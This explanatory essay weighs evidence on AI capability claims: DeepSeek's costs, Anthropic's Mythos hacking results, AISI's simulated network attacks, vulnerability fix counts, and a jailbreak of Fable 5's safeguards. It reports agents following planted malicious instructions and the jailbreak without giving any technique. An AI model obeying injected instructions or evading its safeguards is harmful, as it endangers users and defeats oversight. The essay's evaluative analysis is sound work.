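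CAISI's evaluation that September supports the lower view of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model did better on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

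CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. But it compared models of about the same age, and it reported a finding favourable to DeepSeek, that downloads of the company's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. The worry that Chinese models would spread quickly was better supported than the belief that they had caught up with American ones.

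### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek reported that the computing to train V3 cost $5.6 million. Fist estimated that an equivalent American model had cost about ten times as much eight months before. He cited research which found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 2.5 over eight months, so V3 cost roughly a quarter of what the trend would predict.

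Fist described V3 as not far off the trend, which seems to understate DeepSeek's achievement a little. At the industry's usual pace, a tenfold saving takes about 20 months, so DeepSeek was a year early. That was good engineering, but it did not mean that a few million dollars could buy what American companies were spending billions to build.

The $5.6 million also covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. CSIS's *DeepSeek* points out that the company had a reason to misreport its chips. American law had never allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H100 to China, so admitting to using them would have meant confessing to a crime. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that a House committee had judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the answers of OpenAI's models. If so, the figure also omits some work that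 OpenAI had paid for.

CAISI measured a different cost, the price of using a finished model. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less to run on average, so by the autumn of 2025 DeepSeek was no longer clearly the cheapest choice for a given level of performance.

Later estimates of the gap are close to Fist's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. He attributed the lag partly to a shortage of chips and money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

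A seven-month lag is reassuring about who leads in AI, but less reassuring about the spread of dangerous skills. If the same lag applied to hacking, a Chinese model that anyone can download would match the first version of Mythos by about the end of 2026. CAISI found DeepSeek weakest in hacking, so catching up may take longer.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting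 the flaw.

Anthropic also predicted that such skills would soon spread, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

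The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network. It takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the test did not penalise Mythos for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The testers also gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks on its own once it was inside, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

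In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the difference. A better sign of progress is that the newer Mythos also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares these results with a longer trend. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time an expert would need, that the best models can complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the tests were too easy to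 measure how far above the trend it was. AISI thought it was too early to say whether progress had permanently sped up.

### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* a day after the announcement. He objected that testers had made one of the model's tasks easier by switching off a standard protection. He also thought that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than its predecessors.

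The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, made a similar argument from a hacking benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. He called this solid incremental progress. The gain looks more impressive as a drop in the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. The benchmark also mostly asks models to reproduce known flaws, so it is a weak measure of how well they find new ones.

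Broader measures support the sceptics. METR estimated in May that Mythos could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Marcus responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* by urging readers to calm down. Clawdbytes' 2026 summary of his post, under the same title, mentions a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam that put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, which combines many different tests. Later models are consistent with that finding. Epoch reported in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra 13 months later works out at about 16 points a year.

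This does not conflict with AISI's finding, because a large gain in one skill may raise a general index only slightly. If a model improves by 40 points on one of ten equally weighted tests and stays the same on the rest, its average rises by only four. Mythos therefore appears to have been an ordinary improvement in general ability and a larger one in hacking, and officials were mostly worried about hacking.

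### Could other models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, gave smaller and cheaper models the code behind two of Anthropic's best examples. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the models recovered much of the same analysis. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that all eight models identified a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

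AISLE gave the models a lot of help by showing them the relevant piece of code and, for OpenBSD, even telling them which operations to examine. Mythos had received a whole program and an instruction to find a flaw in it.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test between these extremes. Given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 picked out the right function in 7 of 8 attempts, though only after naming a wrong one. GPT-5.4 did so in 2 of 8. All three leading models tested recognised the flaw when given only the faulty function. Older models could thus often recognise a flaw but were less reliable at finding where to look, which is most of the work in a program with millions of lines.

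The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the company Vidoc Security also tried to repeat Anthropic's results using older models. It notes that neither Vidoc nor AISLE disputed Mythos's overall performance. AISLE also did not ask its models to build a working exploit, a tool that uses a flaw to attack a system.

Mythos has its clearest lead in building exploits. On the ExploitBench benchmark, it gained full control through 16 to 18 of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, so the result is less independent than AISI's. The essay concludes that Mythos was probably much better than other models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but not much better at hacking in general than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to the public. That fits AISI's results.

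### Thousands of flaws, few fixes

If Mythos really found thousands of serious flaws, developers should eventually have fixed many of them. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted Anthropic's first count in May, and the security company VulnCheck tracked the later counts. The figures cover open-source software, not the private code of Anthropic's partners.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported by Anthropic's models | Marked as fixed |
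|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of Project Glasswing's findings had a recorded fix by November. Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the first figures "fishy" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes the later figures as a staggering failure.

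*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames the low number of fixes on a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws. The figures largely support this explanation. By September VulnCheck had calculated that only about a tenth of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Volunteers look after much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

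The share of findings that are real is a better test of the model than the number of fixes. In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic said that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real but only 62.4 per cent as serious, so Mythos overrated the danger in more than a third of cases. Anthropic chose and paid for this process. The results were worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose developers rejected 19 of 34 reports from a related Anthropic scanning service and rated six of the others as minor.

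Companies that owned their code acted faster. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This is probably the best evidence of the model's ability, since Mozilla had no reason to spend its engineers' time on flaws that were not there. An earlier Mythos scan of curl found only one minor flaw, but experts had already searched that code very thoroughly, so both results can be right.

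Anthropic's claim about the model's skill therefore holds up fairly well. There is much less evidence for its warning of severe harm. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Either the flaws were of little use to attackers, or Anthropic kept the details private until developers had fixed the flaws. The count also leaves out any flaws that criminals found with their own AI tools.

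### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

The June dispute was about whether Anthropic could sell a model like Mythos to the public while reliably blocking its dangerous uses. On 22 May the company wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later, and Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

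Officials were probably right to take the report seriously. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so it had little to gain from embarrassing the company. Anthropic would also have had little need for its new classifier if the technique had never worked.

Testers find ways around the safeguards of nearly every model, so one more jailbreak is weak evidence of danger. To judge this jailbreak, an outsider would need to know how often it worked, what it let a user do, and whether the user could have got the same help from GPT-5.5. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards suggests that the danger was limited. The jailbreak was probably real, but no public evidence shows that it was serious enough to justify taking two models off the market.

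### Who gains from a high or a low estimate?

Anthropic gained attention and prestige from describing its product as dangerously capable, shortly before a planned stock market listing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees an old routine of "scare, hype, release". He traces it to 2019, when several of Anthropic's future founders worked on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The dates fit his pattern, but the release of Fable 5 does not prove that the warning was insincere, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release similar models once it had better safeguards. The company also gave up sales of Mythos for months and offered up to $100 million of free use.

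Many of the critics had interests too. AISLE competes with Anthropic in finding software flaws. Schneier, who cited AISLE's research against Mythos, reportedly advises the company. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws. DeepSeek gained customers and prestige from the low costs it reported, and American companies that wanted government support gained from the fear that China was close behind.

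Officials have interests of their own. A testing institute can ask for a larger budget if models look dangerous, and a Chinese model's poor performance helps a commerce secretary who promotes American AI.

Statements that go against a source's own interest should carry more weight, although having an interest doesn't make a claim false. Three such admissions are among the most reliable evidence in this debate. Anthropic itself published the embarrassingly low number of fixes. AISLE conceded that building working exploits might require a model like Mythos. AISI, which might have gained from a bigger scare, stressed that its simulated networks had no defenders.

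### Acting on an uncertain estimate

A government cannot always wait for such disputes to end. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would make serious attacks possible. Delaying a harmless model would cost $2 billion in lost business, and releasing a dangerous one would cost $38 billion in damage. (All these numbers are invented.)

If officials delay the model, the expected cost of a false alarm is 90 per cent of $2 billion, or $1.8 billion. If they allow the release, the expected cost of a missed threat is 10 per cent of $38 billion, or $3.8 billion. They should therefore delay it, even though it is probably harmless. The two expected costs are equal when the chance of danger is 5 per cent. If the true chance were 2 per cent and a company convinced officials, by exaggerating, that it was 10 per cent, they would delay a model they should have allowed.

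This assumes that a delay prevents all the damage. If attackers could use a rival's model instead, the delay would prevent less. In the example, a delay is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 47 per cent of the expected damage. So it matters a great deal to a government whether GPT-5.5 can do what Mythos does. If it can, restricting Mythos alone may achieve little.

Suppose a hypothetical test costs $100 million, misses one in five dangerous models and wrongly fails one in ten harmless ones. If officials delay only the models that fail, missed threats are expected to cost $760 million and false alarms $180 million. Including the price of the test, the total is $1.04 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for a delay without testing, so even this rather poor test would save several times its price.

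The test has to be independent of the company making the claim. Fist complained that Washington first reacted to DeepSeek by relying on the company's own account of its models. He wanted a government team, possibly at NIST, that could predict what foreign models would be able to do before their release and interpret what foreign chipmakers disclose. CAISI has some of these skills, but in June 2026 officials stopped it from publishing its evaluations, so they help only people who have access to them. AISI showed that a government can publish scores, methods and limitations without giving attackers instructions.

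Officials could also publish forecasts and score them afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. An official who gives a 90 per cent chance that an openly released model will complete AISI's 32-step attack by a certain date scores 0.01 if one does and 0.81 if none does. It would take a few dozen forecasts to see who regularly exaggerates. The missile estimates of the 1950s would have scored badly, though secrecy kept the public from seeing them for decades.

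Under a proposal called "radical optionality", a government would in the meantime spend heavily on its ability to respond, for instance by hiring experts, requiring information from companies and preparing emergency plans, but would hold back from strict limits until the evidence supports them. This approach suits a threat like Mythos, where the skill is fairly well established but the harm is not. But a government may use the powers it holds in reserve before it has that evidence. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used such a power in response to a jailbreak that outsiders still cannot assess.
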